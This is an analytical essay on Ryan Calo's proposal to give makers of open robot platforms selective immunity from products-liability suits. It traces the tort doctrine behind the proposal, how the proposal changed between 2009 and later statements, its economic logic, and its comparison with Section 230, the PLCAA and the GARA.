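# Ryan Calo's "Open Robotics" and selective immunity for makers of open robot platforms

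## What Calo proposed, and the law it starts from

In the United States, people injured by a defective product can usually sue the company that made it. In *Open Robotics* (2011), Ryan Calo, a legal scholar then at Stanford Law School, asked Congress to bar some of these suits against makers of open robot platforms, which are basic working robots, with a processor, sensors and moving parts, that other people build on. Makers would be immune when the injury came from the use the owner chose, from software someone else wrote, or from a change to the hardware. They would still be liable for their own faulty designs, which is why Calo called the immunity selective. His reason was mainly commercial. He thought personal robots would improve fastest if outsiders could program and modify them, as they had personal computers, and he feared that a few well-publicised lawsuits would push manufacturers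 toward sealed, single-purpose machines. He offered the immunity as a short-term measure and suggested that robot owners carry insurance so that accident victims would still be compensated.

### Products liability in outline

Products liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries that defective products cause. It is mostly state law, and the rules vary. A plaintiff can often rely on strict liability, which requires proving that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

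Strict liability applies only to people in the business of selling. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) gives the example of a lemonade stand, whose owner is liable only for negligence. Courts have also generally refused to treat information as a product, so a reader who eats a poisonous mushroom on the advice of an encyclopedia has no products liability claim against the publisher. Calo left open whether courts would treat robot software the same way. If they did, the author of a bad robot program might escape strict liability, and the obvious defendant would be the company that sold the robot.

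A product can be defective because a single unit was badly assembled, because the design that every unit shares is flawed, or because a warning is missing or inadequate. Design defects matter most here. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), one of the cases Calo relied on, the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

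These cases depend heavily on foreseeability. A maker must anticipate ordinary carelessness as well as the uses described in the manual. Courts generally ask only whether the type of accident was foreseeable, so it does little good for the maker to show that the particular accident was a freak. What counts as foreseeable depends partly on what people commonly believe a machine can do, so the standard for robots will presumably change as the public gets used to them.

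Almost any accident has many causes, and courts use the doctrine of proximate cause to limit which of them can make someone legally responsible. The plaintiff must show that the defect was a close enough cause of the injury to justify making the defendant pay. Some courts ask whether the defect was a "substantial factor" in the injury. Foreseeability matters here too, because courts usually find a consequence too remote if nobody could have anticipated it.

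Makers commonly answer such claims by arguing misuse, meaning that the user did something with the product that the maker could not reasonably have expected, or alteration, meaning that somebody changed the product after the sale. Neither defence automatically defeats a claim. Under the American Law Institute's summary of the field, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, both are evidence on whether the product was defective, what caused the injury, and how to divide the blame. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held in 1984 that a seller remains liable for a defect present at the time of sale, but is not liable if the alteration created the defect and superseded the other causes.

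Under a related rule, a company that makes a sound component is not liable if somebody else builds it into a defective system. In 2006 a New York appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against two component suppliers after a factory loading system injured a worker's head.

Calo used the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner made by the American company iRobot, to show how these rules apply to a simple robot. Because the Roomba has one job, iRobot can anticipate accidents, such as running over a pet's tail, and either add a warning or change the design. If the design causes an injury in normal use, iRobot may have to pay. But if the owner reprograms the Roomba to act out *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road, the owner is arguably responsible for any accident. People in Austin, Texas, did this. The owner's responsibility is only arguable because, as Calo added in a footnote,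 iRobot apparently knew about the hacking, and a maker that knows what its customers are doing will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

All of this concerns physical injury. If a faulty product causes its owner only financial loss, the economic loss doctrine generally limits the owner to a claim under the contract of sale.

### Open and closed robots

Calo's subject was personal robots, by which he meant freestanding machines for home, service or business use, as opposed to military and factory robots. A closed robot has a set function, runs only its maker's software, and does not allow the consumer to alter it physically. He compared it to a dishwasher. A robot is open to the extent that it meets three tests:

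- it has no set function;
- it accepts third-party software, meaning software from outside the maker, its affiliates and its subcontractors;
- its hardware is modular, so that owners can swap parts or add new ones.

A robot is open in Calo's sense if outsiders can write programs or build hardware, such as a better gripper, that work on it. This differs from open source because the programs and add-on hardware can be proprietary. Calo thought that losing patent protection would discourage inventors. A company could allow outside software but insist on approving each program, as Apple does for the iPhone. Calo treated this as a hybrid, and he worried that the maker would use its veto against programs that competed with its own.

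Calo's model of an open robot was the e-puck, a Swiss robot designed for teaching and research. It has no more specific function, it runs open-source software from third parties, and users can alter and extend its hardware without impairing its performance. The Roomba, as sold by iRobot, is near the closed end of the range and meets none of these three criteria. Owners still made it sing and connected it to the internet, a handbook called *Hacking Roomba* appeared, and iRobot published the specification of an interface for controlling the robot.

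In a September 2010 blog post, *Will Robots Be 'Generative'?*, Calo wrote that so many people had hacked the Roomba that iRobot made a separate product for them to experiment with. That product, the iRobot Create, is a stripped-down relative of the vacuum cleaner for people who want to reprogram and modify it. iRobot therefore sold two closely related machines, one closed and one open, which differed largely in what the company invited its customers to do.

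The Parrot AR.Drone, a small flying robot, is harder to classify. It runs third-party applications, so it meets the software test, but it is hard to alter physically, so it does badly on modularity. Calo did not say whether it has a set function. It is plainly made to fly, though apps can use its flight for different purposes.

Calo accepted that almost no robot would be wholly open or wholly closed, and he did not favor openness regardless of its drawbacks. Hobby kits let users replace nearly every part, but the resulting robots tend to do very little. His claim about innovation allows for degrees of openness, because it requires only that enough sufficiently open platforms be on the market. For an immunity, however, a court has to decide whether a particular defendant qualifies, and Calo conceded in a footnote that this could be difficult. He suggested the three tests as touchstones and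 said that completely open platforms would clearly qualify. He left the exact boundary to later work, so it is unclear whether the immunity would cover a robot like the AR.Drone.

### How the proposal changed

The idea dates from November 2009, when it had a different name and a wider reach. Press coverage had led some people to think that Calo wanted total immunity for robot makers, which he denied in a blog post that month, *Robotics & The Law*. He wanted makers to be immune from "certain theories of civil liability", chiefly those based on the range of things a robot can do, and he thought the threat of lawsuits helped keep designers focused on safety. The suits he wanted to rule out included ones over a dinner guest tripping over a Roomba and a teenager reprogramming the household robot to menace his sister.

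*Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics* (Calo, 2009), a working paper dated 19 November, takes its title from the 1996 statute that keeps courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. In it, Calo tentatively suggested limiting the maker's legal risk where the owner had "programmed, instructed, or 'taught'" the robot to do the harmful thing, or where the harm came from a valid safety mechanism.

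The blog post explains the second situation by comparing robots to cars. Calo wrote that it may be reasonable to hold today's carmakers responsible for airbags that injure people needlessly, because cars are well understood and their parts are standardised. But cars became consumer products before strong products liability law existed, and the personal robot industry might not survive liability that a mature industry can bear. He also had Section 230 in mind as a precedent, because it protects websites whether or not they police their users.

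The 2011 article drops the protection for safety features without giving a reason. The protection would have fitted badly there, because a safety mechanism is normally part of the platform's own design, and the 2011 version lets people sue makers over that design.

Calo also narrowed the class of companies that would benefit. In 2009 he wrote about makers of personal robots in general, and used the Roomba as an example of a machine whose maker needed protection. In a September 2010 blog post, he proposed giving robot makers immunity for what users run on their platforms, and cited firearms and general aviation as precedents alongside the web. By 2011 only open platforms qualified for immunity, and the Roomba had become his standard example of a closed robot, whose maker should answer for injuries in normal use. He also changed how he compared robots to guns. In 2009 he had warned against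 treating robots like guns, whose makers could face liability for weapons that were too easy to modify, but from 2010 he cited the protection that Congress had given gun makers as a model for protecting robot makers.

Calo completed the first draft of the article on 9 November 2010, according to SSRN, an online repository for working papers. The abstract, which the machine-ethics blog Moral Machines reprinted in *Ryan Calo on the Legal Challenges Arising from Open Robotic Platforms* (2010), already used the term "selective immunity". The *Maryland Law Review* published the article in 2011, and Technology Liberation Front (2011) announced a podcast interview about it that August.

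Calo then took the argument to a general audience in *The Need to Be Open*, an op-ed for the news site Mashable that asked for "a narrow immunity". The piece appears to date from late 2013; Payne (2014), in *The need to be open*, linked to it from the robotics site Robohub on New Year's Day. The core proposal is the same, but the examples go further. Calo wrote that if someone adds a chainsaw to iRobot's AVA prototype or downloads "a dodgy app" for Parrot's AR.Drone, the victim should not be able to sue iRobot or Parrot. Yet in 2011 he had used the same two robots to illustrate partial openness, because both were hard to alter physically. The immunity in the op-ed therefore seems to cover partly open robots, even when the injury comes from a kind of modification for which the robot was poorly suited.

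Calo's 2015 article qualifies the proposal without withdrawing it. In Part II he wrote that Congress "will be hard pressed to immunize" makers of robotic platforms, because robots can cause physical harm and the free-speech arguments behind Section 230 are mostly absent. In the next sentence he insisted that robotics needs openness no less than the internet did, and he cited *Open Robotics* in a footnote. He also turned to other ideas. He suggested that tort law might have to rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk, and he raised the idea of a Federal Robotics Commission, which could among other things coordinate an insurance scheme.

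Calo's latest statement is a talk in *The Future of Robots is Open & Proof of Humanity*, a session at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. He shared the session with Clément Lesaege, a software engineer who spoke about a separate cryptocurrency project. The institute lists the recording without a date, but the session probably took place in 2022 or later, because Lesaege mentions "soulbound" digital assets, a term that cryptocurrency developers took up that year. In the institute's summary, Calo repeats his old worry that liability will push robot makers towards closed systems, but he does not call for immunity. According to the summary, companies whose products can cause physical harm have never had protection from liability for third-party misuse. That is hard to reconcile with Calo's 2011 article, which used a statute protecting gun makers as one of its two main precedents.

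## Why liability might push robot makers away from open designs

Calo reached his prediction in four steps:

1. Robots improve faster when outsiders can program and modify them.
2. A maker that invites outsiders in weakens its usual defences when somebody gets hurt.
3. The legal rules that sheltered computer and software companies do not cover physical injury.
4. Makers who face uncertain liability, sympathetic plaintiffs and a reputation for deep pockets will therefore build closed robots, or none.

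The fourth step is a prediction about how companies behave, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### Openness and innovation

Calo borrowed the first premise from writing about the internet, above all from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain calls a technology "generative" if a large and varied public can change it in ways nobody planned. A technology is more generative if it saves more work, can be adapted to more tasks, is easier to learn and obtain, and lets one person's improvements reach everyone else more easily.

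Zittrain's main example is the personal computer. Business computers used to come with custom software, and a customer who wanted an improvement had to negotiate it with IBM. Personal computers were cheaper and less powerful, but anyone could write programs for them. Popular new programs gave people a reason to buy computers, which gave programmers a larger market. Calo expected the same to happen in robotics. He added that if owners can swap in a better gripper, they have less reason to put off buying an expensive robot until the next model comes out.

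Calo's best evidence from robotics was the PR2, a general-purpose robot made by the Silicon Valley startup Willow Garage. It ran the company's Robot Operating System (ROS), which was open source and could also run on other robots. In 2010 Willow Garage gave eleven PR2s, together worth over $4 million, to research groups, hoping that one of them would find a use that made people want a robot. A laboratory at Berkeley soon had a PR2 folding towels and pairing socks. This was real progress by outsiders, but the robot was slow. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson pointed out in *Robotics as Social and Legal Policy*, a 2011 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the well-known video of the towel-folding runs at fifty times actual speed. The PR2 is also weak evidence of what consumers would do with an open robot, because each one was worth more than $350,000.

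Calo used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as a cautionary tale. At first it ran only Sony's software. Sony later published a programming language for it, and owners got round the company's controls to swap programs online. In 2001 Sony demanded that a fan site, AiboHack, take the programs down as a breach of copyright. Owners were furious, and Calo wrote that Sony "arguably never recovered". The dates don't fit that account very well, because Sony released a programming kit for noncommercial use in 2002 and kept the dog on the market until 2006, when it dropped the line to improve its finances. AIBO was therefore more open when it failed than when it launched. Sony was also protecting its copyright, not guarding against injury suits.

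This premise did not describe the market of 2011, when the home robot that people were buying was a closed one. iRobot had sold more than five million home robots by early that year, led by its vacuum cleaners. In 2006, iRobot's Colin Angle had predicted that many simple machines, each designed for its own task, would look after the house. Calo conceded that openness is not enough, because outsiders also need common standards, like the USB port on computers, before building for robots is worthwhile. The premise may still be right about what robots could eventually do.

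### The maker's usual defences

An open robot has no set function, so its maker can hardly list the accidents it might cause and warn about each one. Liability depends heavily on whether harm was foreseeable, but Calo doubted that this would help the maker, because only the type of accident has to be foreseeable. Anyone can foresee that a moving arm may hit somebody, whatever program it is running.

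The cause of an accident is also harder to trace. If a robot running downloaded software drops a pan of hot water, the fault may lie in the gripper, the operating system, the program, or the way two programs interact. Calo cited Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated accidents with a radiation machine called the Therac-25 and warned that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute a computer-related accident to a single cause. Open-source software may also have no single author to blame. The maker can't easily argue that the owner misused or altered the robot, because the robot has no set use and the maker invited alterations. Calo thought that a robot's capacity for modification might even count against its maker.

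Much of this can also work in the maker's favour. *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard 2014), a study of robots and injury law, describes how costly it is to prove a defect. Plaintiffs usually need an expert witness, and their lawyers, who get paid only if they win, turn down cases without large damages. When an injury has many possible causes, the cost of proof may therefore protect the maker. The misuse defence was never very strong for closed products either. Carmakers, for example, have to foresee drunk drivers and fit doors that stay shut in a collision. The rule that protects makers of sound components may also help, unless the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the defective product.

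The first two premises are also in tension. To prove a defective design, a plaintiff must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury at a lower cost than the injury, and Hubbard notes that lost usefulness counts as part of that cost. If openness is as valuable as Calo believed, a closed robot is a poor alternative design. The plaintiff would do better to propose a narrower change, such as a limit on how hard the robot's arm can push. But that claim would be about the platform itself, and Calo wanted makers to remain liable for such claims.

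This makes the second premise weaker than it first looks, but not false, because some states shift part of the burden of proof to the maker, and a maker can spend a great deal defending a lawsuit it wins.

### When software can injure

In the 1980s several legal writers predicted strict liability for computers and software. Calo described how courts instead treated software as goods, upheld sellers' disclaimers, and used the economic loss doctrine to limit disappointed buyers to contract claims. The usual justification is that buyer and seller can allocate a financial loss more efficiently than a court can. People also got used to computers going wrong, and hardly anyone thinks of suing Microsoft because Word froze and a term paper disappeared.

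A trucking company's suit against IBM shows how far this protection goes. The company used a computer system to take orders, dispatch trucks and store distribution records, with daily backups. A disk drive failed and the company lost data. In *Transport Corporation of America, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation, Inc* (1994), Judge McMillian of the Eighth Circuit rejected the tort claim under the economic loss doctrine, noting that the parties had contemplated that the drive might fail. The company could not recover under the contract either, because the seller had disclaimed the remedies.

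After an air crash killed three people, Judge Davis (1983), in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*, upheld the verdicts that the victims' families had won against the publisher of a faulty navigational chart. Fire had destroyed every instrument on board, and investigators found no sign of a fault in the aircraft or of illness in the pilot. The publisher argued that it had provided a service, but Davis replied that the charts were products because the publisher mass-produced them. Although the case concerned information on paper, lawyers often cite it in arguments about software because the bad information led to physical harm.

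Plaintiffs also sued over the Therac-25, which failed to deliver a safe dose of radiation, and over a fuel-delivery system that allegedly made a vehicle stall, killing the plaintiff's grandson. Contracts offer makers little protection against such suits. Hubbard explains that under the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in nearly every state, courts presume that a clause excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable. A contract with the buyer also doesn't limit the claims of a neighbour whom the robot hits, because the neighbour never agreed to it.

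The third premise is therefore correct but limited. The cases show that physical injury gets a plaintiff past the economic loss doctrine. But all these products were closed, as Calo acknowledged of the computer systems, so the cases do not show that the maker of a sound platform has to pay for a stranger's bad program.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, objects to treating physical harm as an essential feature of robots. He argues that physical harm stands out to lawyers only because judges had chosen to limit liability for purely economic loss from digital technology, and Congress had protected online services. If so, the gap in protection results from past legal choices, and courts could make new ones for robots, though they might not. Balkin also shares part of Calo's worry. He thinks robots may strain the idea of foreseeability and that liability without fault may stifle a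 developing field.

### From uncertainty to closed designs

Calo expected the first people hurt by personal robots to make sympathetic plaintiffs, because early buyers would include elderly and disabled people who needed help at home. The defendants would have money; iRobot took in $94.2 million in the third quarter of 2010 alone. Many Americans were already uneasy about robots. Calo wrote that, as of 2011, no test case had involved a general-purpose robot physically harming someone, so makers had no precedent to consult. He thought investors would avoid the industry or fund narrow robots with proprietary software and sealed hardware, and that countries with fewer lawsuits, such as Japan, would pull ahead.

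He named no company that had closed or abandoned a robot for this reason. Hubbard looked at what had happened to earlier automatic machines, and found that people had sued over most of them while the technology kept advancing:

- Elevators, escalators and vending machines produced decades of injury suits and are everywhere.
- Carmakers faced suits over cruise control and recalls over software, and kept adding automation.
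- Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci surgical system, faced about fifty products liability suits. It settled at least one, won a jury trial in 2013 over whether it had trained surgeons properly, and remained a successful company.

Hubbard concluded that liability had not unduly hindered innovation in robotics, but the survey behind that conclusion mostly covers closed machines. One example is the da Vinci surgical robot, which Intuitive's website said nobody can program. The survey also looks at products that reached the market, so it would miss a robot that investors had refused to fund.

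Calo called industrial robots closed, but the standard definition that Hubbard quotes sounds fairly open, since it describes a machine that users can reprogram and, with physical alterations, adapt to a different application. More than 1.2 million industrial robots existed worldwide by the end of 2012. Workers' compensation generally stops injured employees from suing their employers, but they can still sue the manufacturer. Those who did mostly lost. Hubbard suggests that this may be partly because factory robots are easy to design for safety, as barriers can keep people away from them. Barriers are not an option for a robot that helps somebody out of bed.

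Others doubted that robots raised a new legal problem. Anderson recalled in The Volokh Conspiracy that a friend, an economist and lawyer, had dismissed his questions about military robots as "just regular old tort law". Anderson agreed that in one sense this was always true of liability questions, but he thought the answers would still determine whether robotics became open or closed.

### What higher prices can and cannot fix

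Suppose an open robot is worth $2,000 to its buyer. It costs $1,300 to make and sells for $1,500, so the maker earns $200. On average, each robot causes $300 of injury to bystanders. If the maker has to pay for the injuries, it can keep selling the robot by raising the price to $1,800. It would lose $100 on every sale at the old price, but at $1,800 it still earns $200, the buyer still comes out $200 ahead, and the victims are compensated.

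If the robot instead costs $1,800 to make and already sells for $2,000, the maker can't raise the price to cover liability. But this robot creates $200 of value and $300 of harm, so it is better that nobody makes it. As long as makers can predict their liability and buyers get all the benefit, liability stops only the robots that do more harm than good.

The fourth premise therefore needs a reason why this arithmetic would fail, and one candidate is unpredictable losses. Hubbard says that a sensible innovator would buy insurance and treat the premium as the cost of liability, but he concedes that insurers may have no claims data for a novel robot, which may make cover hard to get, very expensive, or both. Suppose a cautious insurer charges $900 for each of the $1,300 robots. Supplying one now costs $2,200, which is more than any buyer will pay, even though the expected harm is still $300.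 The maker could get cheaper cover for a closed robot with familiar risks, and so would have exactly the incentive that Calo described. The problem should shrink as insurers gain experience, which supports Calo's case for a temporary measure.

The other candidate is a benefit that the price does not reflect. Calo touched on this in a footnote about the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani. Hamdani had argued that internet providers would censor too much if they were strictly liable for their users, because providers do not share in the full value of what users do. Calo thought the same applied to robots, since the user gets the value of the robot and the roboticist does not. But buyers pay for what they value, so the argument works only for benefits that go to other people. If owners of the $1,800 robot write programs worth $400 to strangers, the robot creates $600 of value against $300 of harm, but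 the maker cannot charge its buyers for the strangers' $400. If the first premise is right, much of the value of openness goes to people other than the buyer.

### The record since 2011

In the first couple of years after the article, open robotics grew under ordinary liability law. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report by the robotics researcher AJung Moon, counted over 90 institutions contributing code to ROS and described contributions as growing exponentially. When Willow Garage changed how it was funded, a rumour that it was closing, false at the time, panicked researchers who depended on its software and feared losing its sponsorship. Moon wrote that liability was discouraging manufacturers from open systems, but gave no example.

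ROS is a weak test of whether liability discourages openness, because universities have their own rules to stop people getting hurt. Lego's Mindstorms kit is a stronger test. Calo listed it among his open robots, and Lego sold it to children even though, as Moon pointed out, a hobbyist could add a knife. But a small plastic robot can't do much damage by itself, so perhaps liability discourages openness only in robots strong enough to hurt someone badly, which would include most of the ones Calo hoped for.

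At the 2013 conference that Robohub covered, Diana Cooper, a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed dealing with liability by contract. Her Ethical Robot License would divide liability between makers and users, ban weapons, and have people register their modifications in a central database. But a licence binds only those who accept it, so an injured bystander could presumably still sue the maker.

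Calo's article cites Honda's prediction that by 2020 it would sell as many robots as cars, and South Korea's goal of a robot in every home by the same year. Neither happened, although Calo thought lawsuits were less of a threat in Japan and South Korea. This suggests that engineering was a bigger obstacle than liability. The newspaper article that Anderson discussed in The Volokh Conspiracy reported that researchers called robots' skills "brittle", because the robots failed when a task changed even slightly.

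Humanoid robots for the home have now reached the market. In 2025, according to Robohub, the Norwegian-American company 1X announced one that it called "consumer-ready". If the makers of these robots keep their designs closed, that alone would not prove Calo right, since companies have other reasons to keep outsiders out, as Sony did with AIBO. Better evidence would be an insurer refusing to cover third-party software, a company withdrawing an open robot and citing lawsuits, or a court ruling on a general-purpose robot that was sound when sold and hurt somebody while running a third party's program. The elevator, car and surgical suits in Hubbard's survey do not fit those facts.

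## What selective immunity would bar, and what it would leave

Calo considered immunity for every robot maker and rejected it. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to make products safe, he argued, although he admitted that scholars dispute how strong the effect is. He settled on something narrower. Under Part V of the article, nobody could sue the maker of an open platform over an injury that resulted from:

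1. whatever the owner chose to do with the robot, however ordinary;
2. "nonproprietary software" that the owner installed;
3. hardware that the owner added or changed.

Selective immunity would cover both lawful and unlawful uses of a robot, and it would bar suits by injured bystanders as well as owners. Calo wanted to prevent the suits themselves because he thought legal costs had hurt gun makers even when the claims against them were weak.

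Calo probably wrote "nonproprietary" by mistake. Elsewhere he welcomes proprietary programs from outsiders, and when he restates this ground for immunity he calls it "third party software". Taken literally, "nonproprietary" would leave a maker exposed to liability whenever an owner bought a commercial app.

People could still sue the maker if the robot was unmodified and running the maker's own software, or if negligent platform design had "entirely" caused the damage. They could also sue the robot's software developers, whom Calo declined to protect. He reasoned that software companies would already benefit from a market full of open platforms, and that a developer who writes a program for a particular job can foresee its risks better than the maker of a general-purpose machine. When the maker is immune, a victim may be able to sue only the developer and the owner, and a hobbyist who gave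 the program away may have little money to pay damages.

Calo intended the immunity to be temporary but set no expiry date. He suggested that Congress might revisit it once personal robots were common and industry standards existed to guide the courts.

### Five accidents

Calo gives the example of a robot that breaks a neighbour's fence while running a third party's "yard work" program. Under selective immunity, neither the neighbour nor the robot's owner could sue the maker. The neighbour could sue the owner, but would normally have to prove carelessness, and an owner who followed the program's instructions may not have been careless. If the owner wasn't careless, the neighbour could sue only the program's developer, and would get nothing if the developer couldn't pay, despite having chosen neither the robot nor the program.

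Calo also imagined a robotic version of *Katko v. Briney*, a 1971 Iowa case. The owners of a farmhouse had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. It maimed a trespasser, who won damages from them. Under selective immunity, if somebody rigged a robot to attack intruders, the victim could sue that person but not the robot's maker. The maker's immunity is harder to accept if it had advertised how easily a gun would fit. Calo wrote that a robot's mere capacity to carry a weapon should not "by itself" support a complaint, which suggests that further facts could. But none of his exceptions refers to what the maker knew or encouraged.

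Calo said that recovery should be possible when an unmodified robot running its maker's software causes harm, though the victim would still have to prove a defect, as in any products case. This exception conflicts with the first ground for immunity, which covers uses the consumer chose, because an open robot has no set function and the consumer chooses everything it does. Suppose an owner has the robot carry a pan of soup, using the maker's own fetching program, and it scalds a guest. The exception would allow the guest's suit, which the first ground would bar. The exception presumably has to take priority, because otherwise the maker of an open platform would hardly ever be liable, but Calo did not say so.

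Suppose a downloaded program swings the robot's arm too fast and breaks a visitor's wrist. The program was badly written, but the platform also lacked a limit on the arm's force that would have prevented the injury. Calo's text supports two answers. If a suit requires that the platform's design "entirely" caused the damage, the visitor loses, because the program contributed. But the visitor can sue under the standard Calo described three sentences later, a presumption against suit that plaintiffs could overcome by showing that the problem was "clearly related to the platform's design".

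The choice between these standards affects makers' incentive to make robots safe. Suppose a force limit costs $20 per robot and prevents, on average, $50 of injuries. The usual test of negligence weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it should prevent, so the maker ought to fit the limit. But if "entirely" is the rule, and the platform mostly runs other people's programs, a maker that leaves the limit out saves $20 and pays for hardly any of the injuries. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would weaken the incentive to make robots safe, so "clearly related" fits his argument better. That standard also puts the duty to prevent injuries on the company that can fit one safeguard for every program.

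The phrase "clearly related" could bring back most of the suits Calo wanted to stop. The neighbour could argue that the platform should have detected the fence and halted. Lawyers could make a similar argument about most accidents, and the maker would then have to pay experts to argue about what the platform should have done. A workable compromise might require the plaintiff to name a specific safeguard that belonged in the platform and would have worked whatever program was running. Calo offered no such test, though he expected "litigation at the margins".

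In a footnote, Calo compared the immunity to contributory negligence, a fading rule under which plaintiffs recover nothing if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. That rule might justify barring a suit by an owner who installed a bad program, but it gives no reason to bar one by an injured visitor who did nothing wrong.

Neither standard covers manufacturing defects. Suppose a robot running a third party's program drops a heavy box on someone because one joint left the factory cracked. The design is sound and perhaps nobody was negligent, but the maker would still be liable under ordinary products liability law. Calo probably did not mean to abolish that claim, but his wording would bar it once the owner installs outside software, unless a court finds that the software played no part in the accident.

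It is also unclear whether the immunity would cover a platform that accepts only apps its maker has approved, an arrangement Calo called a hybrid. His reasons for the immunity support both answers. A maker that reviews every app has a chance to reject dangerous ones, so it has a weaker claim to protection when one hurts somebody. But if makers lost their immunity by reviewing apps, they would have a reason to stop, even when the reviews are for safety. Congress could protect makers that reject unsafe apps and exclude those that reject competitors, the practice that worried Calo. Courts would then have to determine why a company had rejected an app.

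### The statutes he used as models

Congress had already limited liability for websites, gun makers and makers of small aircraft. Calo modelled his proposal on the website and gun laws, and treated the aircraft law as an example of the blanket immunity he rejected. All three laws differ from his proposal in important ways, and he misdescribed the aircraft law.

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, keeps courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of other people's posts. A visitor whose wrist is broken by a robot can sue its maker without claiming that the maker is a publisher. Calo was relying on the statute's economic effect, because he thought it had let start-ups accept posts from strangers without fearing ruin. Judges could also protect online services through the First Amendment, as a federal court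 did in 1991 when it limited CompuServe's liability. The First Amendment is unlikely to help a company whose robot injures someone.

Under Section 230, a website that is responsible even "in part" for creating content counts as a provider of that content and can lose its protection. By contrast, if a robot maker were liable only for damage that its design "entirely" caused, it would be immune even when it was partly to blame. One stated aim of Section 230 is to remove disincentives to blocking and filtering technology, and a separate clause protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. If Congress followed that model, a robot maker that vetted apps for safety would keep its immunity.

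The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA) is a closer match, because guns cause physical injuries. But it bars only suits that result from "criminal or unlawful misuse", and the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7903* limit unlawful misuse to conduct that breaks a law on the use of guns or ammunition. It is no precedent for barring a suit over an ordinary gardening accident. PLCAA also has six exceptions. Among other things, people can sue:

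- a seller who supplies a gun to somebody likely to use it dangerously;
- a maker or seller that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation is a proximate cause of the harm;
- for breach of contract or warranty;
- over defects in design or manufacture, unless somebody fired the gun through a deliberate criminal act, in which case the law treats that act as the only proximate cause.

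The exception for defects covers faulty assembly, which Calo's wording leaves out. The first two exceptions would also apply to some companies that knew about or took part in the wrongdoing, which his terms do not address.

The two schemes also treat shared blame differently. Congress's stated purpose in PLCAA, as printed in the U.S. Code, was to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by misuse when the gun had worked as intended. Under Calo's stricter standard, by contrast, the maker would be liable only if its design were the sole cause. The part of PLCAA that bars suits omits "solely," so gun makers get more protection than the stated purpose implies. Still, Calo cited the purpose clause to support an immunity that would cover accidents with several causes.

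PLCAA has not kept gun makers out of court. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they designed, marketed and sold guns in ways they knew would arm drug cartels. It relied on the exception for companies that knowingly break sales and marketing laws. A trial court dismissed the suit and an appeals court revived part of it, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* recounts. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers, holding that PLCAA barred the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Justice Jackson added in a concurrence, Howe reported, that Mexico had not tied its claims to particular violations or named the dealers responsible.

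The manufacturers won, but nearly twenty years after Congress passed PLCAA, they still had to litigate in three courts. The justices did not decide how close the link between a violation and an injury must be or, as the Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* points out, which laws count as applying to the sale or marketing of guns. This is a discouraging precedent for Calo's proposal, because he cared about the cost of defending suits as well as the risk of losing them, and an immunity with meaningful exceptions will produce litigation over those exceptions.

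The aircraft statute, the U.S. Congress's *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA), leaves the maker of a small plane liable in the ordinary way for the plane's first eighteen years and bars suits only over later accidents. This is almost the reverse of Calo's description, in which the statute immunises makers of small planes and their parts "for a period of eighteen years". Each new part has its own eighteen-year period, starting at installation. Even after the deadline, people can sue if they were not aboard the plane, were aboard for emergency medical treatment, have a written warranty, or can prove that the maker knowingly hid relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration.

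Congress passed GARA for an old industry, in which people were suing over planes that had flown for more than twenty years. A similar law would do nothing for a robotics start-up with no old robots. GARA's exception for people not aboard also preserves the claims of bystanders, which Calo would bar. The mistake does not damage his argument against blanket immunity, which is about incentives, but it weakens his use of GARA as a reason to act before lawsuits bankrupt the robotics industry. The aircraft makers' recovery is not evidence of what happens when Congress shields new products. GARA's separate time limit for each new part, however, might suit modular robots rather well.

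None of the three statutes has an expiry date. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to allow certain claims over sex trafficking, 22 years after enacting it. There is also some pressure to broaden PLCAA's protection. A discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would rewrite the statute's definitions and have courts dismiss pending cases that met them. An immunity meant to last only until an industry matures should probably include an end date from the start, before there is a mature industry to defend the immunity.

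### Insurance and Hubbard's objections

Calo recognised that the immunity he proposed might leave victims with claims against owners who could not pay. He thought the sight of uncompensated victims might hold back the industry as much as lawsuits would, so he suggested encouraging or requiring owners to insure their robots. The amount of cover would depend on the robot's capacity for harm, including its strength, mobility and autonomy. A small entertainment robot might need almost none, while a security robot patrolling a car park would need a lot. Insurers could also consider how the owner planned to use the robot, whether children or pets lived in the house, and how often the robot would encounter strangers.

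Because owners can modify open robots, someone might insure a harmless one and later buy a dangerous attachment without telling the insurer. Calo thought rough categories would be enough, since the robots then on sale or in development generally could not cause devastating harm. His examples were the five-pound Rovio and the Roomba, which weighs about eight pounds. Neither is much like a machine that could lift a person out of bed, and Calo had used the Roomba as his example of a closed robot.

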